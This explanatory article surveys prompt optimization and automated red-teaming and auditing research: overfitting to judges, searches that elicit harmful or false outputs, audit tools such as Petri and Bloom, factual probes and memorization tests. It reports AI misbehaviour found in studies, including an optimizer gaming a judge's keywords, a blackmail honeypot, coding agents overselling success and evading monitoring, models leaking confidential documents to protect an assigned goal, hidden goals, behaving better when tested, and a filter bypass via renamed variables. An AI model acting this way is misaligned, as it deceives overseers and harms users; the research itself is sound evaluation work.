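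| Questions | Number | Original | Optimized | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 500 | 0.702 | 0.781 | 0.079 |
| Training questions, topics in the key | 12 | 0.606 | 0.695 | 0.089 |
| Training questions, other topics | 12 | 0.783 | 0.874 | 0.090 |
| New questions, topics in the key | 48 | 0.559 | 0.630 | 0.071 |
| New questions, other training topics | 48 | 0.627 | 0.781 | 0.154 |

The answer key did not visibly increase reward, even on the questions it contained. One likely reason is that the agent answered 92% of the training questions correctly before optimization, so the key could correct very few mistakes. Some entries in the key were also wrong.

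However, the samples are small. If gains on the 24 training questions vary as much as those on the test set, the average training gain has a margin of error of about ±0.13, so the result rules out a very large benefit from the key but not a modest one.

Lumer and colleagues also removed the answer key and kept the rules. On 100 test tasks, the original prompt scored 0.684, the rules alone 0.731 and the full prompt 0.767. Either increase could be due to chance, but the rules seem to account for much of the gain.

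### Why the validation score was too high

On the validation tasks, the reward rose by 0.202, from 0.672 to 0.874, more than twice the gain on the test set. The answer key probably contributed little to this gain, although it took up more of the prompt as validation scores rose. Its answers were copied from training, and the validation questions, like the test questions, had no topics in common with the training questions.

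The researchers instead blame the *winner's curse*. GEPA chose the best of seven prompts using only 24 tasks and a judge whose scores vary, so chance probably inflated the winning prompt's score.

GEPA's chosen prompt scored 0.093 lower on the test set than in validation, and luck could explain most of that drop. Rewards on individual tasks have a standard deviation of about 0.28, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.06. If seven equally good prompts had independent errors of that size, the top one would look about 0.08 better than it was. This estimate is rough because all seven prompts were scored on the same tasks, so their errors were partly shared.

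The gap between validation and test gains also ranged from 0.034 to 0.160 across the three seeds, which fits this explanation. A larger validation set would test it, but the researchers didn't try one. If their explanation is right, the prompt overfitted to a small sample and a noisy judge, which can happen whether or not the objective contains an exact answer.

### Naming the failed criterion

The form of the feedback made a large difference. In a separate experiment, Lumer and colleagues varied the feedback the optimizer received on each attempt, then scored every resulting prompt the same way on 120 test tasks. With written feedback on each criterion, the average test gain was 0.075. With only one overall number, the test reward fell by 0.021. Using a coarser three-level score or averaging three judgments made little difference, with gains of 0.079 and 0.059 respectively.

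An optimizer told that a cited page doesn't support its claim can write a rule about checking pages, but one given only the report's score of 0.6 has to guess what to change. Each version had only two runs, so the differences among the three positive results mean little.

This is consistent with the earlier medical experiments, in which one overall judgment from a rubric worked better than separate checks. RL used only the final number in those experiments, so the lack of a written explanation made no difference. RL can also make up for sparse feedback with thousands of attempts, whereas GEPA had 240 here.

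### How much of the gain survives

Other studies also find that gains shrink on new questions. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) optimized prompts for two models on five benchmarks, including law, mathematics and privacy. Across the 17 runs that changed the prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 points on test questions. About two-thirds of the gain carried over to the test questions, compared with about half across the three seeds for the research agent. The validation questions also supplied feedback after the first round, so the rest of the gain may have come from fitting the prompts to those questions as well as from selecting prompts that scored well by chance.

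Average accuracy hid many of the changes in individual answers. On a legal benchmark, one model's score fell by only one question out of 49, but 17 answers changed, with eight becoming right and nine becoming wrong.

Seeing the answers can raise scores far more than it did for the research agent. When Mitra and Mahmud deliberately gave the optimizer test examples as feedback, accuracy reached 95.3%, compared with 73.4% without them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents that found saved answer files while reviewing contracts. They passed all 47 cases, but only 68.1% when they couldn't access the files.

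Optimization can also make a prompt worse. In *MAGE* (2026), the original prompt scored 62.4%, but GEPA's prompts scored 34.0% after optimization on 30 examples. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), adding tips for particular kinds of mathematics problem raised training accuracy from 60% to 66.7% but left validation accuracy slightly below its starting level. *TextReg* (2026) calls such additions "rule narrowing", because each new rule fixes a few training cases and applies to little else. It reports better results on unfamiliar data when the optimizer limits these additions. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) instructs its optimizer not to copy test inputs or expected outputs into the prompt.

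Training on more examples doesn't always improve accuracy on new questions. *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used RL to train a model that writes prompts, with the accuracy of a frozen Qwen3-4B model as the reward. Training on all 30 questions from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition raised accuracy on the 2025 questions only from 47.0% to 47.2%. Training on two carefully chosen questions raised it to 54.0%. With only one question, the training reward rose but test accuracy stayed near or below its starting level.

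Gao and colleagues explain this by separating the variation in prompts' measured scores into real differences between prompts and chance in the model's responses. A prompt that helps with one mathematics question may hurt on another, so averaging over 30 questions makes all prompts score similarly, and chance hides the remaining differences. The researchers therefore chose the pair of questions on which prompts differed most. On an instruction-following benchmark, where good prompts help with most questions, training on all 64 examples worked best.

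The winning mathematics prompt told the model to think freely and include doubts and dead ends. GEPA's prompt for the same task included a formula for one kind of geometry problem, which the researchers describe as apparent memorization, and it didn't improve accuracy. The RL-trained prompt writer received only scores and never read the questions, so it had little chance to copy answers. Detailed feedback helps an optimizer find useful rules but also gives it material to memorize.

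### Moving prompts between models

A prompt can also fit one model too closely. In the original GEPA experiments, prompts optimized for Qwen3-8B still raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts optimized for GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, found less consistent transfer. They tested six optimizers on eight models, using chess puzzles that count as solved only if every move matches the stored solution. When they tried one model's prompt on another, accuracy rose in 31 of 49 combinations, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

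Of the eight models, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from the prompt optimized for it, but that prompt hurt five of the seven others. A prompt optimized for Jev 1.13, one of the weakest models, helped all seven others by between 0.2 and 3.1 points. A prompt can therefore produce a large gain on one model without containing generally useful advice.

The puzzle gains also didn't clearly carry over to playing chess. For the three models tested before and after optimization, average move quality against a chess engine improved slightly, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. Solving a puzzle means finding a winning tactic, while ordinary play includes many balanced positions without one.

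### What generalization bounds guarantee

Learning theory can limit how far a prompt's error on new examples exceeds its error on the examples used to choose it. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, use a family of results called PAC-Bayes bounds. For a single prompt $q$ and $m$ examples, a standard version gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}}(q) \le \text{error}_{\text{seen}}(q) + \sqrt{\frac{-\ln P(q) + \ln(m/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

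$P(q)$ is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's text. Short prompts in ordinary wording have higher probabilities and so get tighter bounds. For example, "Is this hate speech?" had a log-probability of −17.4 given a sentence describing the task, while a longer prompt that spelled out a definition had a log-probability of −83.3. With 160 examples and 90% confidence, the added term is 0.28 for the short prompt and 0.53 for the long one.

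The bound is useless for the research agent's prompts, which total about 3,600 words. Even if each word lowered the log-probability by only 1, the added term with 24 examples would be almost 9, and an error rate can't exceed 1. Long prompts may still generalize well, and the research agent's prompt did improve test results, but the bound can't guarantee that they will.

Madras and colleagues' best bound, from a different version of the formula, was 0.47, while the prompt's actual test error was 0.11. They used only a few hundred examples, and earlier bounds that came within a few points of the true error needed far more data. Choosing prompts to minimize the bound gave slightly lower test errors than choosing them for accuracy, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

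These guarantees depend on three main assumptions. The examples must be independent samples from the same source as future cases, the loss must not take extreme values too often, and $P$ must not depend on the examples used to measure the error. The guarantees therefore don't cover new topics or a different model. They also can't show that the score measures the right thing.

### A loop that learned the judge's vocabulary

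Wahi reports a case in which the scoring method was flawed. In a system for reviewing contracts, an agent explained each fault it found, and a judge model checked whether the explanation agreed with a human reviewer's reason. The judge was supposed to accept any wording with the same meaning, but it favoured certain keywords. The optimizer exploited this by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt to surround every explanation with standard phrases full of those keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding faults didn't change.

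The optimizer had overfitted to a behavioural criterion without memorizing any answers. A test on new contracts wouldn't expose this if it used the same judge, because the phrases raise that judge's scores on any contract. Memorized answers are easier to detect because they don't help with questions about new topics. The same kind of overfitting occurs in RL, where models learn to trigger a checker's mistakes on every problem.

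A different measure can expose the trick, as precision did here. For the research agent, Lumer and colleagues rescored 12 test tasks with a judge from another company. The gain was 0.129 with the new judge and 0.069 with the original judges, so the improvement probably didn't come only from tailoring outputs to the original judges.

Wahi's evidence comes from single runs on mostly small sets of cases, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how often. The system now checks proposed changes for passages of about ten or more words copied from training cases. It also checks whether a new rule would still be correct if someone replaced every test case. A time limit taken from company policy passes this check, but the same limit inferred from three failed cases doesn't, even if the wording is identical.

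## Red-team searches for an exact string or for a behaviour

Testers can also use prompt search to look for failures. In red-teaming, they try to make a model misbehave before its users encounter the problem, and they increasingly have another model write the test prompts. A developer wants to learn which failures the model has, what triggers them and how often users will encounter them. A search can score very well on its objective without revealing any of this.

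### A model that copies text when asked

Li and colleagues call their prompt-writing model an *investigator*. In string elicitation, as described earlier, it looks for the prompt that makes a given text $y^{\ast}$ most likely:

$$\arg\max_x\; p(y^{\ast} \mid x),$$

where $p$ is the model under test. The investigator first learns from ordinary prompts and responses in reverse, guessing the prompt from the response. DPO then trains it to favour whichever of two prompts makes the given text more likely.

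Some DPO runs produced mostly prompts that contained the target text. Given a passage about red pandas, the investigator wrote nearly the same passage as its prompt, and the tested model repeated it. This satisfies the objective but shows only that the model can copy, not whether it would ever write such a text for a user who hadn't supplied it.

To discourage this, the full objective includes the terms for variety and fluency mentioned earlier. If $q(x \mid y^{\ast})$ is the probability that the investigator writes prompt $x$, it maximizes

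$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[\log p(y^{\ast} \mid x) - \beta_1 \log q(x \mid y^{\ast}) + \beta_2 \log p(x)\big].$$

The $\beta_1$ term rewards diversity, because it is larger when the investigator spreads its probability over many prompts. The $\beta_2$ term rewards fluency, because $p(x)$ is tiny for gibberish. When both weights are 1, the best investigator writes each prompt with probability proportional to $p(x)\,p(y^{\ast} \mid x)$. By Bayes' rule, that probability is $p(x \mid y^{\ast})$, the probability that the prompt was $x$ given that the text $y^{\ast}$ followed it.

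Suppose the investigator has only two prompts to choose from. One asks for a copy and produces the text 90% of the time. The other leads up to the text naturally and produces it 30% of the time, but is ten times as likely as the first to occur in ordinary text. Without the two extra terms, the investigator always asks for a copy. With both at full weight, it does so only 23% of the time.

DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model approximates both terms, but it didn't prevent the collapse. Li and colleagues therefore trained the investigator in rounds, penalizing prompts that earlier versions of it were likely to write. In later rounds, it found prompts that supplied related facts or began an article in which the text would fit. The scores below are log-probabilities, so values closer to zero are better.

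| Investigator | Average score | Best of several prompts | Diversity (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | −1.23 | −0.84 | 0.90 |
| After DPO | −0.92 | −0.62 | 0.40 |
| Four rounds combined | −1.15 | −0.53 | 1.43 |

DPO has the best average and the least variety. The combined investigator is worse on average but finds the best individual prompts, which matter more in a search.

### Using an exact response to reach a behaviour

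In rubric elicitation, the score comes from a judge model $p_J$, which answers a question $R$ about the response $y$. If $a$ is the desired answer, the investigator maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[\log p_J(a \mid R, y)\big],$$

again with terms for diversity and fluency.

Searching for prompts directly with this score did no better than SFT alone in an early comparison, where both averaged −1.13. A two-stage method worked. One model writes a response that would satisfy the rubric, and the investigator then searches for a prompt that makes the tested model produce that response. This raised the score to −0.70, slightly better than the −0.77 of the prompts behind the original responses. Equivalently, the judge's typical probability for the desired answer rose from about 0.32 to 0.50.

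A literal target is therefore useful as an intermediate step even when the goal is a behaviour. The searcher can choose another target response if the first is hard to elicit, and the final test still uses the behavioural criterion.

Li and colleagues used this method to search for prompts that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct support 3,600 incorrect answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They also searched for unusual behaviours, using 3,804 rubrics based on descriptions of disorders in a psychiatric manual, such as one about intrusive thoughts and repetitive actions. The search succeeded for 85% of the incorrect answers and 81% of the unusual behaviours.

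A rubric counts as a success if any of 25 prompts works. If each prompt had the same independent chance of working, a chance of about 7% would produce the 85% result. The 85% does not measure how often the model gets ordinary questions wrong.

Some successes are also doubtful. For the false claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, one prompt was a first-person horror story, which the model continued. The response supports the claim, but it looks more like fiction than a factual mistake. The same Llama model also served as the judge during training, which risks rewarding prompts that succeed only because it judges them wrongly.

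A fixed agreeable opening is a biased proxy for harmful compliance because it leaves out the rest of the response. Li and colleagues therefore added a judge of the whole response when they used such an opening.

### When the string appears without the behaviour

In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the search to conversations. They trained a small model with RL to play the user, and tested whether five other models would abandon a correct answer under pressure, forget a preference the user had stated, or produce harmful text. After a few thousand queries per model, the average success rates were 45%, 19% and 77% respectively. One version of the small model wrote a single user message and another wrote two, and the averages use whichever version did better on each of the five models.

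Fixed conversations from an older benchmark made the models abandon a correct answer in only about 4% of cases, almost all of them with the oldest model. Huang and colleagues conclude that fixed tests quickly become too easy. Their results on forgotten preferences are less clear, because 20 fixed conversations exposed failures 25% of the time on average, more often than the search did. The search did better only on the two largest models.

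The harmful-text experiment allows a direct comparison between a string and a behaviour. Huang and colleagues counted how often a response contained the target string and, separately, how often a judge decided that the response produced or endorsed the harmful content. Averaged over the five models, the results for single messages were:

| Source of the test prompts | Contains the string | Shows the behaviour |
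|---|---|---|
| SFT on ordinary conversations | 4% | 15% |
| RL search | 94% | 77% |

Most of the harmful responses that the SFT prompts elicited are worded differently from the string, so the string count misses them. After RL, the count overstates the problem because it includes responses that quote the string to condemn it.

The judge also made errors, but smaller ones. Measured against human labels on 345 responses, 90% of those it labelled harmful were harmful, and it identified 96% of the harmful ones. If those rates hold throughout, the 77% corresponds to a true rate of about 72%. The judge of forgotten preferences reported failures more sparingly. Of the failures it reported, 94% were real, but it missed 17% of the real ones.

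A phrase can also be ambiguous, because a model may use the same words to correct an error or to abandon a correct answer. To find the second behaviour, the researchers rewarded prompts that made "I made a mistake" and similar phrases likely. In one published conversation, Qwen3-8B wrongly added that Anthony Hopkins had won an Oscar for *The Theory of Everything*. It was partly justified in later admitting a mistake, but it also withdrew a correct statement about Hopkins's 2021 award.

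The search also tended to settle on one pattern for each tested model, such as flatly insisting that the answer was wrong. Training on just one example produced an average success rate of about 30% across the set, so these patterns are real weaknesses rather than accidents of wording. But a high success rate can come from a single weakness, so it doesn't show how many others exist. In the two-message version, the simulated user just repeated itself until the researchers added a penalty for overlapping messages.

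### Audits with an auditor and a judge

Audits based on a judge can look for behaviour that nobody would have written down as a target text. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) describes a public catalogue of unexpected behaviour that the non-profit lab Transluce built using automated searches. The catalogue contains more than 1,300 patterns and 175,000 transcripts from six open-weight models. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about a moral dilemma. Other behaviour was dangerous, such as encouraging self-harm.

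The judge answers a list of yes-or-no questions. An early version counted advice to put ice on the skin as self-harm, and the search tends to find such mistakes, especially when the real behaviour is rare. People therefore labelled the transcripts the search found, and a language model revised the questions until the judge consistently agreed with the human labels. One successful transcript can't show how often a behaviour occurs, so the team then sampled many more responses to each prompt. Some behaviours appeared in about 1% of responses and others almost every time.

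Anthropic's open-source tool Petri tests a model for many kinds of misconduct at once. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language. An auditor model plays the users and simulates any tools, adapting to what the tested model does, and a judge scores the transcript. Anthropic first ran Petri in 2025 on 14 models with 111 scenarios, and has since used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Meridian Labs, an evaluation non-profit, now develops the tool.

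In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), each of two auditors ran 181 scenarios on every model and three judges scored each transcript, which gives 1,086 scores per model. But the absolute scores mean little, because they depend on how many scenarios could trigger the behaviour. They are more useful for comparing models.

Reading the transcripts can change what a score seems to mean. In some Petri scenarios, models tried to report their employer for wrongdoing that was explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. In a simple tally, these reports would count the same as any others. Anthropic suggests the models were partly following a familiar story, which is a different problem from being too quick to act on real harm.

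A companion tool, Bloom, measures one chosen behaviour in depth. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tested it on models with planted quirks, and it distinguished nine of ten from the unmodified models. The tenth quirk was self-promotion, which the unmodified model showed about as often as the modified one.

The best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores, and the next best reached 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the true value of the first figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92. The researchers had also refined the judging instructions using these two models' mistakes, which probably raised both correlations.

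The choice of auditor can matter as much as the choice of judge. One planted quirk made the model grow peppier over the conversation. Most auditors found a gap of about six points out of ten between the altered and unaltered models, but GPT-5 found a gap of one point. A low score may therefore mean that the auditor failed to bring out the behaviour.

Audits can also miss a problem entirely. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an investigator agent found a deliberately hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents.

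### From a successful search to a risk in use

Auditors can exploit a behavioural criterion by telling the model to misbehave, much as they can exploit an exact-string target by including the string in the prompt. *BLOOM-WILT*, an extension of Bloom, instructs the judge to give a lower score when the auditor directly requests the behaviour, just as a string search can penalize prompts that contain the target text.

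In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead search for categories of ordinary questions. They score each category by the average response to many questions in it, and discount questions that openly ask for bad behaviour. They found that a model was much more likely to predict AI supremacy when a question about future technology was in Chinese and asked for a list. A user could easily ask such a question, whereas a prompt tuned word by word may never occur outside the test.

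Criteria can also be too narrow. Thomson found that the built-in scoring of the blackmail honeypot described earlier counted blackmail only if the model mentioned its leverage directly in an email to the victim, so it missed other forms of the same threat.

Scenarios should be realistic because models may behave better when they recognize a test. In Petri, revised scenarios and a filter for implausible auditor behaviour produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models mentioned being tested. But the revisions also made some temptations so subtle that models overlooked them, and a model that overlooks an opportunity to misbehave scores as well as one that notices it and declines.

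Even a realistic failure doesn't show how common the problem is. Anthropic warns that failure rates from such searches may not be comparable across models, since testers adapt the scenarios to each model. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that for Transluce's audit of mental-health conversations, OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymized patterns from user chats to make more than 50,000 simulated conversations more realistic.

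The other way is to judge real transcripts instead of searching. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that severe cases of overselling success and of evading monitoring each appeared in just under 2% of a public set of coding sessions, but in at most 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions. So the rate depends heavily on who is using the agents and for what, which a search can't show.

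### What exact strings offer in return

Searching for an exact string takes less compute than searching for a behaviour and is easier to steer. One pass through the tested model gives the string's probability, without generating a response or running a judge. The probability also changes smoothly, so a tester with access to the model's parameters can compute gradients that indicate which changes to the prompt would help. Raising the string's log-probability from −40 to −20, for example, is a large improvement. A judge reading sampled responses would see no difference, because the chance of sampling the string is still about two in a billion.

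An exact-match score is also reproducible, while a judge may score the same transcript differently each time. Gupta and colleagues found that scores varied considerably across repeated judgments when GPT-5 was the judge, but hardly at all with Claude models. A developer can get part of this benefit without specifying the output. For example, Bloom has a mode that gives every model the same fixed prompts, which makes comparisons fairer while the judge still accepts any wording.

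An exact target helps measurement most when the behaviour is very rare. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studies how often, over many possible inputs, a model's most likely next token is one particular token. Ordinary sampling nearly always gives an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$. With a single-token target, researchers can use the model's internal scores to estimate such probabilities, but few harmful behaviours can be reduced to one token.

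Transluce's propensity bound brings some of this precision to behaviour described in words. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, which carries a summary of the work, it gives a lower limit on how often and how strongly responses meet a criterion. A Transluce talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, explains that rare behaviour gives RL too few rewards to learn from, so a separate model proposes responses. A standard bound of this type shows why that helps. If $B$ is the behaviour and $r$ is a proposal model that writes only responses showing it, then

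$$\log P(B \mid x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim r}\big[\log p(y \mid x) - \log r(y)\big].$$

The bound uses the tested model's probability for exact responses, so it can improve long before the model produces one of them by chance. But the proposal model can choose among many responses, and no single wording defines success. The bound is loose if the proposal model misses the forms the behaviour usually takes, so a low value isn't evidence of safety.

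*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test prompt is to elicit a behaviour, then extrapolates from the highest of those probabilities to a much larger number of prompts. Developers can use this to anticipate failures that a small test would not show, provided that the test prompts resemble what users will write.

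## Probes that look for an exact answer

Researchers also use prompts, called probes, to measure what a model already knows or how it would act. A probe might be a sentence with a missing word, a multiple-choice question or the opening of a document from the training data, and the researcher checks whether the model gives a specified answer. If it doesn't, that is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge or behaviour, because different wording might have worked. Researchers therefore often optimize the probe, but the optimized probe can end up giving the model the answer, as when investigator models copied the target text into their prompts.

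### Fill-in-the-blank tests of facts

LAMA, a 2019 benchmark, tests language models on facts with sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". It has one handwritten sentence template for each of 41 relations, such as place of birth, and up to 1,000 facts per relation. The model passes if the word it ranks as most likely is the stored answer, here "Florence". BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words, got 31.1% right.

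Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* that a model might fail on "Obama is a ___ by profession" but succeed on "Obama worked as a ___". A score from one prompt is therefore only a lower bound on the model's knowledge. They raised accuracy to 39.6% by finding better prompts and combining them.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) automated the search. For each relation, the method places five or seven "trigger" tokens between the subject and the blank. It uses gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would most increase the probability of the stored answers to a batch of training facts. It then tests the best candidates and keeps the one that gives those answers the highest probability. The resulting prompts are rarely readable. One prompt for the kind of music a person plays was "Hall Overton fireplacemade antique son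 alto ___".

These prompts raised BERT's accuracy to 43.3%, and Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contained more factual knowledge than earlier estimates suggested. As precautions, they had kept training facts out of the test and prevented the search from putting proper nouns or training answers into the prompt. But they also noticed that the prompts often just made the most common answer more likely.

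Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed why the precautions weren't enough. The answers in LAMA follow patterns, so facts about some subjects help predict facts about others. French accounts for 60% of the native languages, for instance, and Antarctica for 72% of the continents. A simple classifier that counted words in the training facts, without a language model, got 24.6% of the test facts right. It got 62.0% right for manufacturers, because names like "BMW M Coupe" contain the answer.

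They then trained prompts for a version of BERT whose parameters were all random, so it contained no facts. Their own method, OptiPrompt, which trains vectors that take the place of words in the prompt, still scored 19.9% on the random network and 50.8% on the real BERT. AutoPrompt scored 0.0% and 44.6%.

AutoPrompt's score of zero on a random network doesn't show that its prompts ignore patterns in the training data, because a random network is harder to search. On the real BERT, its prompts for six relations produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. One of them made BERT answer "bishop" to every question about the position a person had held. Even a readable prompt can push BERT towards one answer. Adding "a" to the end of "has the position of" raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, when the true share was 27.3%.

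BERT may also know facts that are easy to guess, so subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 wouldn't give its real knowledge either. Zhong and colleagues instead called a fact "easy" if it could be predicted by the word-counting classifier or by a partly or fully randomized BERT fine-tuned on the training facts. About 31% of the facts were easy. The table shows the real BERT's accuracy in percent.

| Prompts | All facts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
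|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt outperforms the handwritten prompts by 27 points on easy facts but only 2 on hard ones, so most of the knowledge it seemed to uncover could have come from its training facts. OptiPrompt's gain of almost 9 points on hard facts is better evidence of knowledge in BERT, although some hard facts may follow patterns that the three controls missed.

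Later tests use many prompts for each fact. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) found that models hold more knowledge than even the best single template reveals. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) says that a model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one context, and *knows* the fact if it answers correctly however the question is phrased and in whichever direction it is asked. One successful prompt can show only that the model encodes the fact.

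### Prefixes trained towards one answer

Chen (2026), in *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, trained vectors much like OptiPrompt's to make models give wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly. The questions were syllogisms, such as "All R are Q, all Q are P, therefore all R are P", and the model had to decide whether the conclusion followed. Chen placed a short sequence of these vectors, called a soft prefix, before the prompt and left the model unchanged. Training made "invalid" more likely for valid arguments, and a second term in the training objective rewarded the correct answer on every example. Extra premises can't make a valid argument invalid, so every change from "valid" to "invalid" on these arguments is an error. In another task, the prefixes made models accept inconsistent statements as consistent.

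The prefixes still worked on logical forms absent from training, even when Chen also changed the words in the syllogisms or rephrased the prompt. With these changes, the prefixes overturned 72% to 90% of the targeted answers in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 53% to 72% in Qwen3-8B and 40% to 56% in Gemma 4 31B. For valid arguments, Gemma's rates were 56.2% with new words and 54.4% with rephrased prompts. Random prefixes of the same length and magnitude overturned less than 1%. Each of these tests used only six targeted logical forms. However, trained prefixes also beat random ones by 37 to 99 percentage points in all 16 comparisons across other splits of the data.

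The prefixes mostly made the models prefer one answer, rather than finding a flaw in how they handle particular arguments. Gemma answered "invalid" to at least 93% of all the examples in these tests. Only 24 of the 256 logical forms are valid, so a model that always answers "invalid" gets every valid argument wrong and everything else right. Adding a fixed bonus to the score for "invalid" overturned 78.3% of the targeted answers in Qwen3.6 and damaged none of the others.

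The preference persisted in Qwen when Chen randomized whether A or B stood for "invalid", so it was for the meaning of the answer and not the letter. But prefixes trained on one task rarely worked on the other, succeeding at most about 12% of the time in Qwen3.6. Training towards an exact answer therefore produced prefixes that carried over well to new wording but didn't reveal anything the model already believed.

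### Exact and near copies of training text

To test for memorization, researchers often give a model the start of a training document and check whether it continues with the exact text. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues showed that this test misses near copies. They built a filter that blocks any token that would complete a sequence found in the training data. Models still produced the text with altered spelling or punctuation, or with "&" in place of "and". The code assistant GitHub Copilot had a similar filter and wouldn't complete a well-known function from the game *Quake*. But when the researchers translated the variable names in the prompt into French, it reproduced the function with French names.

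They then counted a continuation as memorized if its similarity to the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, was above 0.75. They found up to twice as many memorized passages this way as with exact matching. But they chose the threshold by inspecting examples, and they warn that the count may be too high or too low.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, measure the probability that a model writes any continuation $v$ within $\varepsilon$ edits of the true one, $y^{\ast}$:

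$$p_{\text{near}} = \sum_{v:\ \text{dist}(v,\, y^{\ast}) \le \varepsilon} p_\theta(v \mid \text{opening}).$$

This is the probability of a set of accepted texts, as in the first section, and when $\varepsilon = 0$ the set contains only the exact target text. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B writes the exact continuation 14.3% of the time. Counting two near copies as well raises the total to 35.8%. One of these near copies is the model's most likely continuation, so a test that checks only the most likely continuation for an exact match would miss the passage.

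Replacing up to two tokens in a 50-token passage already gives more than a trillion acceptable texts, too many to add up their probabilities one by one. Cooper and colleagues instead search for the most likely continuations, which gives a lower bound on the sum and takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. They count a passage as extractable if the probability is at least 0.001. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, 2.57% of passages were extractable when near copies were included, and 1.42% when only exact copies counted. Including near copies raised the probability for some passages from zero to more than 0.85.

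A looser match also makes it easier to mistake predictable text for memorized text. A model can continue a list of the months without having seen that particular document. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes how to allow for this by setting the probability threshold using text the model never trained on.

### Stated choices and observed actions

Probes of a model's conduct often ask it to choose between two options, which makes the answers easy to score. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, compared such choices with what the model went on to do. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct a goal, such as keeping a regional hospital open, that it could protect only by doing harm, such as leaking confidential documents. They presented each of 94 such conflicts in six ways.

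| What the model had to do | Harmful choice or action |
|---|---|
| Choose one of two labelled options | 37.5% |
| Describe its next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Make one tool call | 73.8% |
| Act in a mailbox, with the harmful option stated | 45.3% |
| Act in a mailbox and infer the harmful option | 25.4% |
| Act in a mailbox, find the facts and infer the option | 2.8% |

The model looks about half as harmful in the forced choice as it does when it has to make a tool call. The low 2.8% rate is weak evidence of the model's willingness to do harm, because in 84% of those runs it neither did the harm nor refused. Among the remaining runs, roughly one in six was harmful. A judge model labelled the runs, and one of the researchers agreed with 25 of the 30 labels they checked.

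In a separate experiment, researchers inserted an answer to a forced-choice question into the transcript as if the model had given it, then told the model to act. The model took the harmful action 98% of the time after an inserted harmful choice and 3% of the time after an inserted refusal, so it acted consistently with the answer already in its context. Asking for a choice first can therefore change the conduct that the choice is meant to predict. All these results come from one model, and the size of the gaps may be different in others.

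### Reports of hidden behaviour

An auditor can also ask a model to describe its own behaviour, so that the question doesn't have to specify the answer. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested this on seven versions of Qwen3-14B with hidden behaviours, such as switching to French after a rare token, and one version with none. Without further training, models with hidden behaviours usually describe themselves as ordinary assistants.

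SAR trains a small set of extra parameters for each model. It compares the model's internal activity on its fine-tuning data with its activity on ordinary prompts, and takes the average difference as a direction that represents the learned behaviour. Training then keeps the model's activity close to that direction while the model answers general questions about itself. An earlier method, Introspection Adapters, trains one set of parameters on many models with known behaviours and applies it to new models.

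A judge model accepted any wording that described the right behaviour, and a question counted as a hit if the judge accepted at least one of five answers. SAR had an average hit rate of 66% and Introspection Adapters 39%. This measure is generous, because five independent answers that were each right 20% of the time would give a hit rate of 67%.

Both methods often reported behaviours that the model didn't have, SAR in 29% of all answers and Introspection Adapters in 59%. Introspection Adapters, the older method, scored 100% on a model that inserted French phrases but 0% on the one that switched to French, for which it nearly always reported something false. Even SAR's correct reports often gave a false trigger, such as a greeting in Spanish. SAR also needs the model's fine-tuning data, and the researchers tested it only on behaviours learned through SFT.

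### Telling discovery from creation

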